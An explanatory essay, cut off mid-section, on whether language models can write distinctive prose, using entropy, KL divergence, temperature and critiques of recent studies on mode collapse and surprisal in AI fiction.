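# Can language models write distinctive prose? Entropy, mode collapse and attractor states in text generation

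## How a language model writes, and why its prose might be bound to be ordinary

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People who read a lot of their output notice the same words, plots and sentence rhythms in answers to unrelated requests. A commenter on the forum post *LLMs and Literature* gave many models variants of one fantasy-story request and reported that the heroine's love interest was yet again a scholar with "ink-stained fingers".

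Some writers and researchers regard the ordinary prose of language models as a fault in current products. Others think it follows from how any language model works, so a model can write distinctive prose only by luck. Which view is right depends on how the models produce text, a process that is simpler than the results might suggest.

### One token at a time

A model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed list that usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one splits into several. Given some text to start from (the context), the model computes a probability for every token on the list. A sampling routine then picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the end of the context. These two steps repeat until the routine picks a special token that marks the end. Tokens are never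 removed during this process, so although the model can write a second draft further down, an odd word in the first line stays in the context and affects the probabilities for every word after it.

In a simplified example, only four words can follow "The cat sat on the". The model gives "mat" a probability of 1/2, "sofa" 1/4, and "roof" and "piano" 1/8 each.

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so "mat" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "piano" of 3. The entropy of the distribution is the average surprisal when words turn up as often as the model says they will:

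$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac18\cdot 3+\tfrac18\cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits}$$

Four equally likely words would have an entropy of 2 bits, and one certain word an entropy of 0.

A writer with other habits might choose "piano" half the time, "roof" a quarter of the time, and "sofa" or "mat" an eighth of the time each. Her entropy is also 1.75 bits, but when the model scores her sentences, the average surprisal is 2.625 bits. This average is the cross-entropy of her text under the model, and its excess over her own entropy, 0.875 bits, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Swapping the writer and the model usually changes the divergence, though not in this example.

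Joe Stech, who edits a series of science-fiction anthologies, proposes KL divergence as a measure of voice in *The Information Theory Behind Why AI Writing Sucks* (2026), a guest article for Pangram, which sells AI-text detection. He treats an author's voice as a probability distribution, which readers notice when the author makes choices that a model's distribution fails to cover. Entropy would not measure this difference, since the writer's and model's distributions above are equally spread out but still quite different.

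Users and developers can adjust the draw through a setting called temperature, written T. The sampling routine raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they sum to one again:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

| Next word | Model (T = 1) | Surprisal under the model | Model at T = 0.5 | Model at T = 2 | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.73 | 0.37 | 1/8 |
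| sofa | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1/8 |
| roof | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1/4 |
| piano | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1/2 |

Halving the temperature cuts the entropy from 1.75 bits to about 1.19, and doubling it raises the entropy to about 1.94. As T falls towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so this cat always sits on the mat. But temperature never changes the ranking of the words. No setting puts "piano" ahead of "mat", so adjusting the temperature can't make the model choose words as the writer does. Stech similarly complains that temperature flattens everything indiscriminately, whereas an author breaks the rules in particular places.

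### From base model to assistant

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In the first, a developer runs the model over a very large body of text, mostly from the web, books and computer code. At each position, the training program takes the surprisal of the actual next token as the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it slightly. The average error is the cross-entropy of the text under the model, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with five more questions, as if completing an exam paper.

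Post-training covers every step that turns a base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-token training on a much smaller set of chosen example responses, from which the model learns the habit of answering.

Preference tuning uses comparisons in which judges, either people or other models, pick the better of two responses to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the judges' choices, then adjusts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

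Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has become a large part of post-training for the leading models. A model attempts mathematics problems or programming tasks many times, a program checks each result without assessing the prose, and training makes the successful sequences of tokens more probable.

### The argument

The claim that language models are bound to write ordinary prose is usually made in a sentence or two, but it rests on four premises.

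1. Next-token training favours probable text.
2. Post-training favours it further.
3. Generated text becomes context for what follows, so patterns feed themselves.
4. Distinctive prose depends on choices that are improbable in their context.

Therefore language models cannot reliably write distinctive prose.

In *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, an issue of the newsletter Read Max, Max Read calls the first step a "well-rehearsed account", in which the model follows the path of least resistance and so repeats the most familiar formulations. *LLMs and Literature* responds to an essayist who makes a similar point, that ChatGPT predicts the average essay about *Macbeth*. It replies that this is true for a generic request but not for an unusual one, because an unusual context makes other continuations probable. A model that gives a word a high probability also doesn't always choose it. The model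 in the example above draws a word other than "mat" half the time.

Stech uses a hypothetical example to argue that post-training favours bland prose. An idiosyncratic response might get 5 out of 5 from one judge and 2 from another, while a bland one gets 4 from both, so training moves the model towards the bland one. Stech describes this as a penalty on variance, but the bland response wins because its average is higher (4 against 3.5), and a divisive response that averaged 4.5 would beat it. The argument must therefore also assume that unusual prose loses more with the judges who dislike it than it gains with those who love it. That is plausible for paid judges in a hurry, though Stech's scores are invented and no data supports them. A commenter on *LLMs and Literature* suggests another explanation, that because many errors are rare events, training that punishes errors teaches the model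 to prefer what is common, in plots and ideas as well as spelling.

The third premise is that some features of style reinforce themselves. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) uses the term "absorbing stylistic states" for features that, once they have appeared, make the text after them much easier to predict. A heading makes another heading likely, and the first item of a numbered list all but guarantees a second. A semicolon has no such effect. Over a long response, a self-reinforcing feature has many chances to start and few to stop. Mahapatra proposes this to explain why headings were on average about 169 times as frequent in the output of 13 models as in a baseline of human text, while semicolons appeared at about 3 per cent of their baseline rate. Mahapatra also attributes part of the gap to the fact that people mostly ask models for explanations, which have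 more headings than text in general, whoever writes them.

Stech attributes a recognisable voice to rare choices that an author makes consistently. Consistency matters because a random number generator also produces rare choices. Strange Loop Canon's *Can we get an AI to write better?* measures the surprisal of prose and cautions that high surprisal does not make a sentence good.

The argument also leaves unclear which distribution "probable" refers to. Training on a large body of text favours what is common in that text, while post-training favours whatever earned a reward, which may be uncommon in human writing. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that frontier models over-use rare n-grams (runs of a few words that seldom occur together), nouns turned into verbs, and inanimate subjects, compared with paraphrases. The effects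 were smaller overall for essays than for conversation. According to the Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, they attribute this to training for mathematics, code and reasoning, which rewards dense text over text that readers can follow. If they are right, some current prose is tiresome because its wording is improbable by human standards, and the second premise has to be read as a claim about what is probable under the model's own distribution.

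### The strong version: any next-token generator

The strong version of the conclusion is that any system that writes by predicting the next token can only write ordinary prose, however it is trained. The weak version is that this limit comes from current methods of training and sampling.

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, has made the most explicit case for the strong version. In *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, he argues that the way a language model produces its output caps its creativity at the boundary between amateur and professional work. Dolan (2025) explains the calculation in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*. Cropley defines creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty. An effective next word is one that fits, which for a language model means a probable one, and the more probable a word is, the less novel it is. If effectiveness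 is E on a scale from 0 to 1, novelty is 1 − E and creativity is E(1 − E), which peaks at 0.25 when E = 1/2. In the University of South Australia's (2025) announcement of the result, Cropley said that a skilled writer can occasionally produce something truly original, while a language model "never will", and that expert-level creativity would require a new architecture.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion is built into the definitions. Suppose effectiveness (E) is the probability that the model gives a word. Then "mat" in the example above, with probability 1/2, scores the maximum of 0.25, and "piano" scores 1/8 × 7/8, or about 0.11, even if a human novelist chose it and the whole story depends on it. Scored this way, no human sentence could exceed 0.25 either. Human writers can exceed it only because the comparison allows their words to be both fitting and surprising, which the formula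 rules out for models by setting novelty equal to 1 − E. Dolan notes that this is a simplification, and that the analysis assumes greedy decoding or simple sampling and leaves out varied prompting and human editing.

Judging a word against a five-word context also leaves out the earlier text. After two pages about a cat that haunts a concert hall, "piano" may be the most likely next word, even though few other stories would contain it.

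In 2024 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion by counting choices. In the passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, he argues that a ten-thousand-word story takes something like ten thousand choices, and that a person who types a hundred-word prompt has made about a hundred of them. The program must fill in the rest. According to the summary in Programmable Mutter's *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*, it does so either by averaging other people's choices, which gives the least interesting choices possible, or by mimicking a known style. The count of choices is a good point about who deserves credit for the story, but it doesn't support the averaging claim, which is a separate, factual claim about models.

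Other strong claims don't rely on the four premises. In *Why AI Is Incorrigibly Didactic* (The Atlantic, 2026), Kirsch argues that AI writing cannot challenge how people see, even on request, because people find new uses of language by drawing on their experience of reality, which AI lacks. Sam Kriss catalogued the mannerisms of AI prose in The New York Times Magazine in 2025 and, as Read describes the article, traced them in part to the same lack of experience. Read doubts this explanation, arguing that vague sensory language is an easy effect that impresses people who are skimming, and that fine-tuning on their approval would produce it whether or not the model had a body. Better judges could therefore fix the fault on Read's account, but not on Kriss's.

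### The weak version: models as companies now build them

Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* says that Kriss, the journalist Jasmine Sun and the neuroscientist and novelist Erik Hoel all agree that language models write badly. Sun and Kriss agree less about the cause. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, Sun (2026) summarizes an essay for The Atlantic in three reasons: good writing is hard to evaluate and so hard to train for; it is not a business priority, and other post-training goals get in its way; and it needs grounding in real life. Only the first two reasons concern post-training, so Sun partly agrees with those who blame post-training for everything.

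Sun thinks the evaluation problem may be the easiest of the three to solve. One person hired by a data company to evaluate writing told Sun about instructions to judge tone by counting exclamation marks and to grade fan fiction for factuality. Laboratories don't have to write their marking schemes that way. Sun points to a 2023 study by the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty, for which literary agents, professors and other experts drew up 14 criteria for short stories. The experts largely agreed when they applied the criteria, and they graded the models' stories lower than the human ones.

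Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, states the weak version in the most detail in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*. Preference tuning balances style against helpfulness, clarity and honesty, and style is the hardest of these to measure. Pooling the preferences of many users removes quirks, because users disagree about which quirks they like. Companies also train models to stay neutral, but Lambert thinks the best writing has opinions. The underlying reason is money, since no company will give up performance in mathematics and coding for slightly better prose. Lambert expects the handicap to last for some years but sees no fundamental obstacle in the longer run. Read accepts most of this and adds that the strong version remains untested, because nobody has seriously tried to build a model that is great at writing.

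If post-training causes the problem, base models should be free of it, and several forum writers say they are. The commenter on *LLMs and Literature* calls mode collapse, the concentration of responses on a few types, the major problem with AI writing and says base models do not have it. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2023 that base models may have unused ability in creative writing, which will stay hidden as long as companies apply RLHF. A novelist in The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free* similarly remembers InferKit, a text generator from before ChatGPT, for its non sequiturs, startling juxtapositions and disregard for the relevant and the polite. Lambert agrees that post-training squashes a model's style, but finds that base models can produce great writing, though not dependably.

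Mahapatra measured how often 24 features of style appeared, relative to human text, in the output of four pairs of base and post-trained models, and found no statistically significant difference within any pair. But in three of the pairs the average over-use more than doubled after post-training, in one case from 8 times the human rate to 105 times. Four pairs with such scattered results are too few to show that post-training makes no difference, so the finding does not refute the forum writers.

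Of the 13 models, Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from 2024, used "delve into" the most, at 178 times the human rate. *Generative AI mode collapse*, also on Branwen's site, suggests this could happen because so much ChatGPT text has spread across the web, and into the data developers use to build competing models, that even models without RLHF pick up its habits. A base model from after 2022 may therefore have learned to predict text by AI assistants as well as by people.

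## Surprise, range and distinctiveness

The fourth premise of the argument is that distinctive prose depends on choices that are improbable in their context. People often express this by saying that good prose has high entropy, which can mean three things. It can mean surprise, where the words within a text are hard to predict; range, where a writer's responses to the same prompt differ a lot from one another; or distinctiveness, where readers can tell the prose from everyone else's.

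Someone who hits the 26 letters and the space bar at random produces 4.75 bits of surprisal per keystroke, which no predictor can reduce, and almost never types the same page twice. Random typing therefore has plenty of surprise and range, but it has no voice, because nobody could tell one random typist from another. A columnist, by contrast, might open every piece with the weather, keep each sentence under ten words and end on a proverb. These habits let regular readers guess what is coming and recognize the author without a byline.

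The sentence about the cat shows the same thing in numbers, with the KL divergence in the last column.

| Who chooses the last word | Own entropy (bits) | Surprisal under the model (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| The writer with other habits | 1.75 | 2.63 | 0.88 |
| A writer who picks "piano" 97% of the time and each other word 1% | 0.24 | 2.97 | 2.73 |
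| Someone who picks among the four words at random | 2.00 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

The piano obsessive has by far the lowest entropy and is the furthest from the model.

A model can also have either range or surprise without the other. One that picked at random among a thousand stale plots would have a wide range, though each story would be predictable after its opening. If a model answered every request with the same strange poem, the poem would still surprise a new reader, but the model would have no range. Entropy over whole responses is only a rough measure of range, because a thousand rewordings of one plot count as much as a thousand different plots (about 10 bits).

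So the fourth premise is true only if "improbable" means improbable for other writers, not for the writer in question. But the premises about training concern the model's own probabilities. A model that gave "piano" the highest probability could write distinctively by always choosing its most probable word. Defenders of the argument therefore have to show that what is probable for a model is also what readers expect from everyone else, which isn't obvious. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, cites work in which expert readers identified AI text with near-perfect accuracy, so current models, at least as a group, write distinctive prose.

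### Authors and models continue the same stories

The most direct attempt to measure the difference between professional fiction and model fiction is *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026), which comes from a literature department. Sui starts from critics such as Empson and Iser, who held that literature needs ambiguity and gaps for the reader to fill. The paper examines whether models avoid uncertainty, using short stories from The New Yorker (2010 to 2019) and stories that skilled writers wrote in workshops.

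For each sentence of a story, Sui gave a model all the preceding text and had it write a continuation with the same number of tokens as the original sentence. Sampling used a temperature of 1 and did not exclude unlikely tokens. Sui then used the same model to measure the surprisal of every token in the original sentence and in the continuation. The experiment covered 28 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, with about 9,000 sentence pairs from The New Yorker and 23,000 from the workshops. The models included base models, "instruct" models (post-trained to follow requests), and "thinking" models (also post-trained to reason at length before they answer).

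The authors' sentences had between 2.03 and 3.90 times the surprisal of the models' sentences, taking the median for each model. These are some of the ratios for The New Yorker:

| Model | Base | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | – |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | – |
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 2.74 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 3.32 |
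| Gemma-3-4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | – |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | – |

The base models all had similar ratios. Post-training raised the ratio in most families, by more than three quarters in Gemma-3-4B, but hardly changed it in Llama and Mistral. The thinking models had higher ratios than their base models in all three families where the two could be compared. Size made little difference to the base models' ratios, but instruction tuning tended to raise the ratio less in larger models. In OLMo-2, the increase fell from 0.83 at 7 billion parameters to 0.17 at 32 billion, though in the largest Gemma model it was still 1.27. None of these models is close in size to the ones most people use, so extending the trend to those models would be a guess.

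Sui reports a wider gap for The New Yorker than for the workshop stories and reads this as a sign that better writing is more uncertain. This difference holds for perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a perplexity of *k* means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among *k* equally likely tokens. The pattern is weaker in surprisal itself, and the ratio was higher for the workshop stories in six of the twelve instruct models.

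Fiction did not stand out on this measure either. Sui repeated the test with eight instruct models on student essays, Reuters news and amateur stories from Reddit, and found median ratios of 3.07 for essays, 3.31 for news and 3.11 for stories. If the ratio measured literary uncertainty, news should not have had the highest median.

### What the ratio measures

Sui concludes that models write with two to four times less entropy than professional authors. The ratio doesn't show that, because its two halves measure different things. If *p* is the author's distribution and *q* the model's, the author's text costs the cross-entropy, which *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) splits as follows:

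$$H(p,q)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The model's own text costs only H(q). The ratio is therefore

$$\frac{H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}{H(q)}$$

and it can be large because the author is uncertain, because the model is certain, or because the two have different habits.

Suppose only two words are possible. The author picks "piano" with probability 0.9 and "mat" with 0.1, while the model has these the other way round. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, each has the same entropy:

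$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.325$$

But the author's words, scored by the model, cost far more:

$$-0.9\ln 0.1-0.1\ln 0.9=2.08$$

That is 6.4 times the surprisal of the model's own words. The ratio is larger than any in Sui's study, even though there is no difference in entropy. If the author did the scoring instead, the model's words would look 6.4 times as surprising as the author's.

The ratio's denominator, a model's average surprisal on its own samples, is informative by itself because it estimates the model's entropy. Sui reports that it fell after instruction tuning in nine of eleven model families and rose slightly in Llama and Mistral. In Gemma-3-4B, it fell from 1.14 to 0.76 nats per token on The New Yorker, while the surprisal of the human authors' sentences under the same model rose from about 2.5 to about 2.9. So post-training made most of these models less varied in their choice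 of tokens. It also made human prose harder for them to predict, which increased the ratio further.

The author's entropy is much harder to estimate. A published story contains only one next sentence, and we can't tell from it how many others the author might have written. Estimating the entropy would require many continuations of the same opening, from either one author or many. Using many authors would measure something different, because the differences between them would count as entropy too.

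Psychologists collect this kind of data for single words by asking many people to guess the next word in a text. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) compared such answers with the probabilities of GPT-2, an early model, and found that it failed to reproduce human variability, especially where many continuations were plausible. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-2 and two other older models gave far too little probability to the words people supplied. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) still describes the divergence between large models and human choices as meaningful. The KL term is therefore greater than zero, at least for single words, but nobody has measured its size for literary fiction in this way.

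Sui's result for base models is puzzling for another reason. Training minimises a model's average error on human text. If that error differed from the model's own entropy, a small change in temperature would lower it, so a base model's ratio should be close to 1, at least for text like its training data. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested base models of up to 72 billion parameters on texts including Reddit stories and found entropy higher than the error on human text, which would put the ratio below 1. The excess grew as the models generated more text, a drift that *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported for GPT-2.

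Sui's continuations are one sentence long, which leaves little room for drift. That would explain a ratio near 1, but not one above 2. Professional fiction may be less familiar to base models than Reddit stories are, but Sui tried Reddit stories only on post-trained models, so the results can't show whether this explains the difference. Until someone runs both procedures on the same stories, the figure of 2 for base models is weak evidence that next-token training alone makes prose too certain.

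### Adjusting for context and changing the scorer

Sui anticipates part of the objection and offers two replies. One is a measure called pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how probable a sentence's tokens are with and without the earlier story:

$$\mathrm{PMI}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ln P(t_i\mid \text{story},t_{<i})-\ln P(t_i\mid t_{<i})\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence, and $t_{<i}$ stands for the tokens in it before the one being scored. A rare name has a low probability in both terms, so its rarity largely cancels out, leaving how much the story helped to predict it. The authors' sentences had lower PMI than the models' for all 28 models, by 1.44 to 2.60 nats per token. Sui interprets this as models relying too heavily on what the story has already established. Fiction did stand out on this measure, with a gap of 2.15 nats for the amateur stories,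 compared with 1.71 for essays and 1.73 for news.

Sui argues that the subtraction also cancels a model's familiarity with its own output, but it can't do so fully. The model drew its sentence from the probabilities in the first term, so that term favours its own sentence. In the example with two words, suppose that without the story the model gives each word a probability of one half. Its own choices then have an average PMI of 0.37 nats, and the author's have an average of −1.39. The model's and the author's entropies are still equal, but the PMI gap is 1.76 nats, which is typical of what Sui measured.

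A related measure, conditional PMI (CPMI), takes the average surprisal and adds the log-probability without the story, but only for tokens with a surprisal of at least 2 nats. Its gap was positive for some models and negative for others. Sui shows that the signs are mixed because the authors' higher surprisal raises the measure while the added log-probabilities lower it. A text with more tokens above the threshold also has more negative log-probabilities added, so even a consistent gap would be hard to interpret as a difference in how writers use context.

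The other reply is much better. In an appendix, Sui used one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to score the authors' sentences and the continuations of four other instruct models, so that no model scored its own text.

| Text | New Yorker: surprisal | New Yorker: PMI | Workshop: surprisal | Workshop: PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3.11 | 1.31 | 2.78 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.85 | 1.73 | 2.56 | 2.05 |
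| OLMo-3-7B | 3.06 | 1.77 | 2.71 | 2.12 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.74 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.74 | 1.93 | 2.41 | 2.35 |

The ratio was between 3.2 and 3.9 when these four models scored themselves, but only between 1.02 and 1.16 with the outside scorer. The PMI gap has the same direction but shrinks to between a fifth and just under half of its former size, and the CPMI gap becomes negative in every case. Sui accepts that a substantial share of the original surprisal gap came from the models' familiarity with their own output, and treats PMI and CPMI as the main evidence.

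This meets the self-scoring objection for the four models, and a small gap in surprisal and a clearer one in dependence on context remain. But it doesn't isolate entropy, because an outside scorer's figure for any text is still entropy plus a KL term. That term is probably smaller for text by another chatbot than for text by a novelist. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) gives a reason to think so. It used two unrelated model families to measure how much more familiar a story was to a post-trained model than to its base model. The two families' results correlated across stories at 0.68 and 0.80, which suggests that much of this familiarity comes from a shared chatbot style.

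A base model from another family gives a fairer measure, since it hasn't had that training. By this measure, the stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini collected from post-trained models had 7 to 9 per cent less surprisal than the base model's stories in one family and about 24 per cent less in the other. They also warn that such measurements can mislead for very short texts, which look surprising because the first tokens of any text are hard to predict. One model's entire story was the word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token until they put the writing prompt in front of it.

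Other comparisons between human and model text also find modest gaps. In the paired texts of *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026), the models' versions had 6.5 per cent less surprisal, although their words were longer and rarer and their vocabulary more diverse. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) scored 200 samples with GPT-2 and found a perplexity of 30 for machine text and 40 for human text, which means the machine text had roughly 8 per cent less surprisal. Yet a standard file-compression program shrank the machine text less, as one would expect if its wording were more varied. Whether model prose counts as "low entropy" can thus depend on the tool. These results fit with the finding that frontier models over-use rare word sequences, because a word that is rare in the language can still be the one another model would predict at that point.

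### Surprise and quality

Even a large gap in surprisal would matter to readers only if surprise made prose better. Sui tested whether it does with a reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained on pairs of AI-written passages and expert edits of them, treating the edits as better. The rank correlation between surprisal and the quality score averaged 0.07 for the authors' continuations and 0.11 for the language models', so surprisal accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in rank, or less. PMI had correlations of −0.11 and −0.08 with the score, so sentences that depended less on the earlier story scored slightly higher.

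Sui calls the link strong in the abstract but modest in the appendix, and argues there that what matters is its consistency across 28 models. For the authors' text, this consistency is less impressive than it sounds, because the passages and their quality scores were the same every time. Only the model that supplied the surprisal changed, so the 28 results are repeated measurements of one relationship.

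The test may also understate the link, because the reward model scored passages of 150 to 400 words while the surprisal covered only the last sentence. But the reward model was trained to score edited AI text above the original, so it may give high scores to whatever models rarely write. That would make its scores correlate with surprisal even if surprisal didn't matter to readers.

There is some evidence that quality peaks at high but not maximal surprise. In 34 per cent of the combinations of model and dataset, the quality of the authors' text rose with surprisal and then fell, with a peak about two standard deviations above the average. All of these cases came from the workshop stories. The New Yorker stories showed no peak, and the correlation between surprisal and quality was 0.02. Sui suggests that edited professional fiction is already near the best level of surprisal. That is possible,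 but the same numbers would appear if surprisal were unrelated to quality among good stories. Few passages lie two standard deviations above the average, so the data give little indication of where the decline begins.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid 26 professional writers to read passages closely and mark whether individual phrases made sense, fitted their context and seemed original. Phrases that met all three criteria counted as creative. The researchers compared these judgements with each phrase's novelty, defined as its perplexity relative to the trillions of tokens the models had trained on. A one-standard-deviation increase in novelty nearly doubled the odds that a writer found a phrase creative.

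But about 91 per cent of judgements on the most novel quarter of phrases were still negative, partly because the writers found only 7 per cent of all phrases original. A quarter of the creative phrases had below-average novelty. One of them, "Even when you're here, you're not here", uses plain words and works because of the relationship it describes. GPT-5's whisper that "embarrassed the chairs" was highly novel, but the writers marked it as unfit for its context. For the two open models in the study, more novel phrases were less likely to fit. Saakyan and colleagues found no such trade-off in the human passages.

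Human writing can apparently be both surprising and coherent. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) compares stories that people and models wrote for the same sequences of film images. The human stories had higher perplexity and higher coherence scores.

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, try to capture the combination in one quantity. They propose that the choices in excellent writing are hard to predict without knowing the characters, plot and theme, but almost forced once these are known. Their measure is the mutual information, H(X) − H(X|Y), where X is the choice and Y is all those constraints. Gibberish has a high H(X), but knowing the story doesn't make it any easier to predict, so the difference is zero. They compared 20 literary passages with deliberately degraded versions, and the original scored higher every time.

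That test is small and shows only that the measure can detect damage. Zou and Xu also claim that enough constraints automatically make a choice surprising, which doesn't follow. If the context makes "mat" certain to be the next word, readers will expect it.

Their conclusion also seems to clash with Sui's. PMI is a rough version of the same quantity, with the earlier text as the only constraint, and in Sui's data lower PMI went with slightly higher quality. Both results could be right. Degrading a good passage breaks its links to the story, but the competent sentences that depend most on the story may often be clichés. PMI doesn't distinguish a cliché from a carefully prepared surprise. Suppose "mat" and "piano" each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 without context. If "The cat sat on the" raises the probability of "mat" to one half, and two pages about a haunted concert hall do the same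 for "piano", both words have a PMI of 8.5 nats.

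## Whether next-token prediction itself narrows prose

The first premise of the argument is that next-token training favours probable text. If this means that training makes a model's writing more ordinary than the text it learned from, the premise is false for a perfectly trained model. It may still be true of real models, which are all imperfect.

### What the training rewards

Training lowers the cross-entropy of the training text under the model. The text's own entropy is fixed, so training can only reduce the other part, the KL divergence. Write *p* for the frequencies in the text and *q* for the model's probabilities. Since ln *x* is never more than *x* − 1,

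$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=-\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}\;\ge\;-\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}-1\right)=1-\sum_i q_i\;\ge\;0$$

where the sums run over the tokens that occur in the text. The divergence is zero only if *q* equals *p* for every token, so the error is lowest when the model's probabilities match the text exactly.

Next-token training penalises a model for being too narrow as well as for being too varied. Suppose that in the training text the cat sits on the mat half the time, on the sofa a quarter of the time, and on the roof and the piano an eighth of the time each. A model with these probabilities has an average error of 1.75 bits. A model that raises "mat" to 3/4 and halves the rest has an error of 1.96 bits, and one that gives all four words the same probability has an error of 2 bits. A model that gives "piano" no probability at all has an infinite error, because "piano"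 does appear in the text.

The same holds for whole texts, because the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. A perfect model, sampled at a temperature of 1, would write each continuation of a prompt as often as people do, so its prose would be as varied as the writing in its training data.

An accurate next-token predictor would also keep the writers it learned from distinct, rather than averaging them as Ted Chiang's remark suggests. If half the stories that begin with a cat are domestic and put it on a mat, and the other half are ghost stories and put it on a piano, the model picks "mat" or "piano" with equal probability. The chosen word then becomes part of the context and makes the rest of that kind of story likely, so the model writes one kind or the other. Mixing the two would be a modelling error, because none of the stories in the example do so.

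Given a generic prompt, a model that perfectly matches its training data will still write mostly ordinary prose, because most prose on the web is ordinary. If one story in a thousand on the web is memorable, the model will write a memorable story about once in a thousand attempts. To get one more often, the user has to prompt for something less typical.

### Probable words and typical texts

A model follows the path of least resistance under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Sampling produces very different text, and the difference grows as the text gets longer.

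Suppose a program draws the cat's resting place a thousand times. The most probable sequence is "mat" a thousand times, with a surprisal of 1,000 bits. Sampled sequences average 1,750 bits, with a standard deviation of only about 26, so the program will practically never produce the most probable one. It will produce a sequence with roughly 500 mats, 250 sofas, 125 roofs and 125 pianos. Each such sequence is about 2<sup>750</sup> times less probable than the one with only mats, but there are so many that together they have nearly all the probability.

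This is an instance of the asymptotic equipartition property, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. For a long sequence of *n* draws,

$$-\frac1n\log_2 P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\to\;H$$

so almost every sampled sequence has a surprisal per word close to the entropy *H*. Information theorists call these sequences the typical set. In real text each word depends on the words before it, and the result then also requires the statistics of the source to be stable over time.

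A typical sequence in this sense contains rare words at their usual rate, so it isn't necessarily bland. Lowering the temperature reduces that rate. At a temperature of 0.5, the thousand draws would contain about 45 pianos instead of 125, and greedy decoding would produce none. So the sampling method alone can make a model's output look far more conventional than its training data, even if the model learned that data accurately.

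### When the model is imperfect

Real models never match their data exactly, and it matters which way they miss. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, study this for supervised fine-tuning, which is also next-token training. They measure range by the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws for the same prompt coincide:

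$$C(q)=\sum_i q_i^2$$

1/C is the number of equally likely choices that would give the same collision probability, which is about 2.9 in the cat example. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by that of the target text. The model is too narrow if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

Now imagine training many models on different samples of the same text. Let *b* be the difference between their average probabilities and the true ones. Then

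$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)]=C(p)+\text{variance}+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,p\cdot b$$

where the variance measures how much the models differ from one another. The variance and the squared bias can only make models narrower on average. The last term can have either sign: it is positive when the models lean towards what is already common in the target, and negative when they lean away from it.

Variance between models narrows the output of each one. In an extreme case, a model trained on a single sentence about the cat would give that sentence's last word a probability of 1. The average probabilities across many such models would be exactly right, but each model could produce only one ending.

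Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in collision probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence, measured in nats:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

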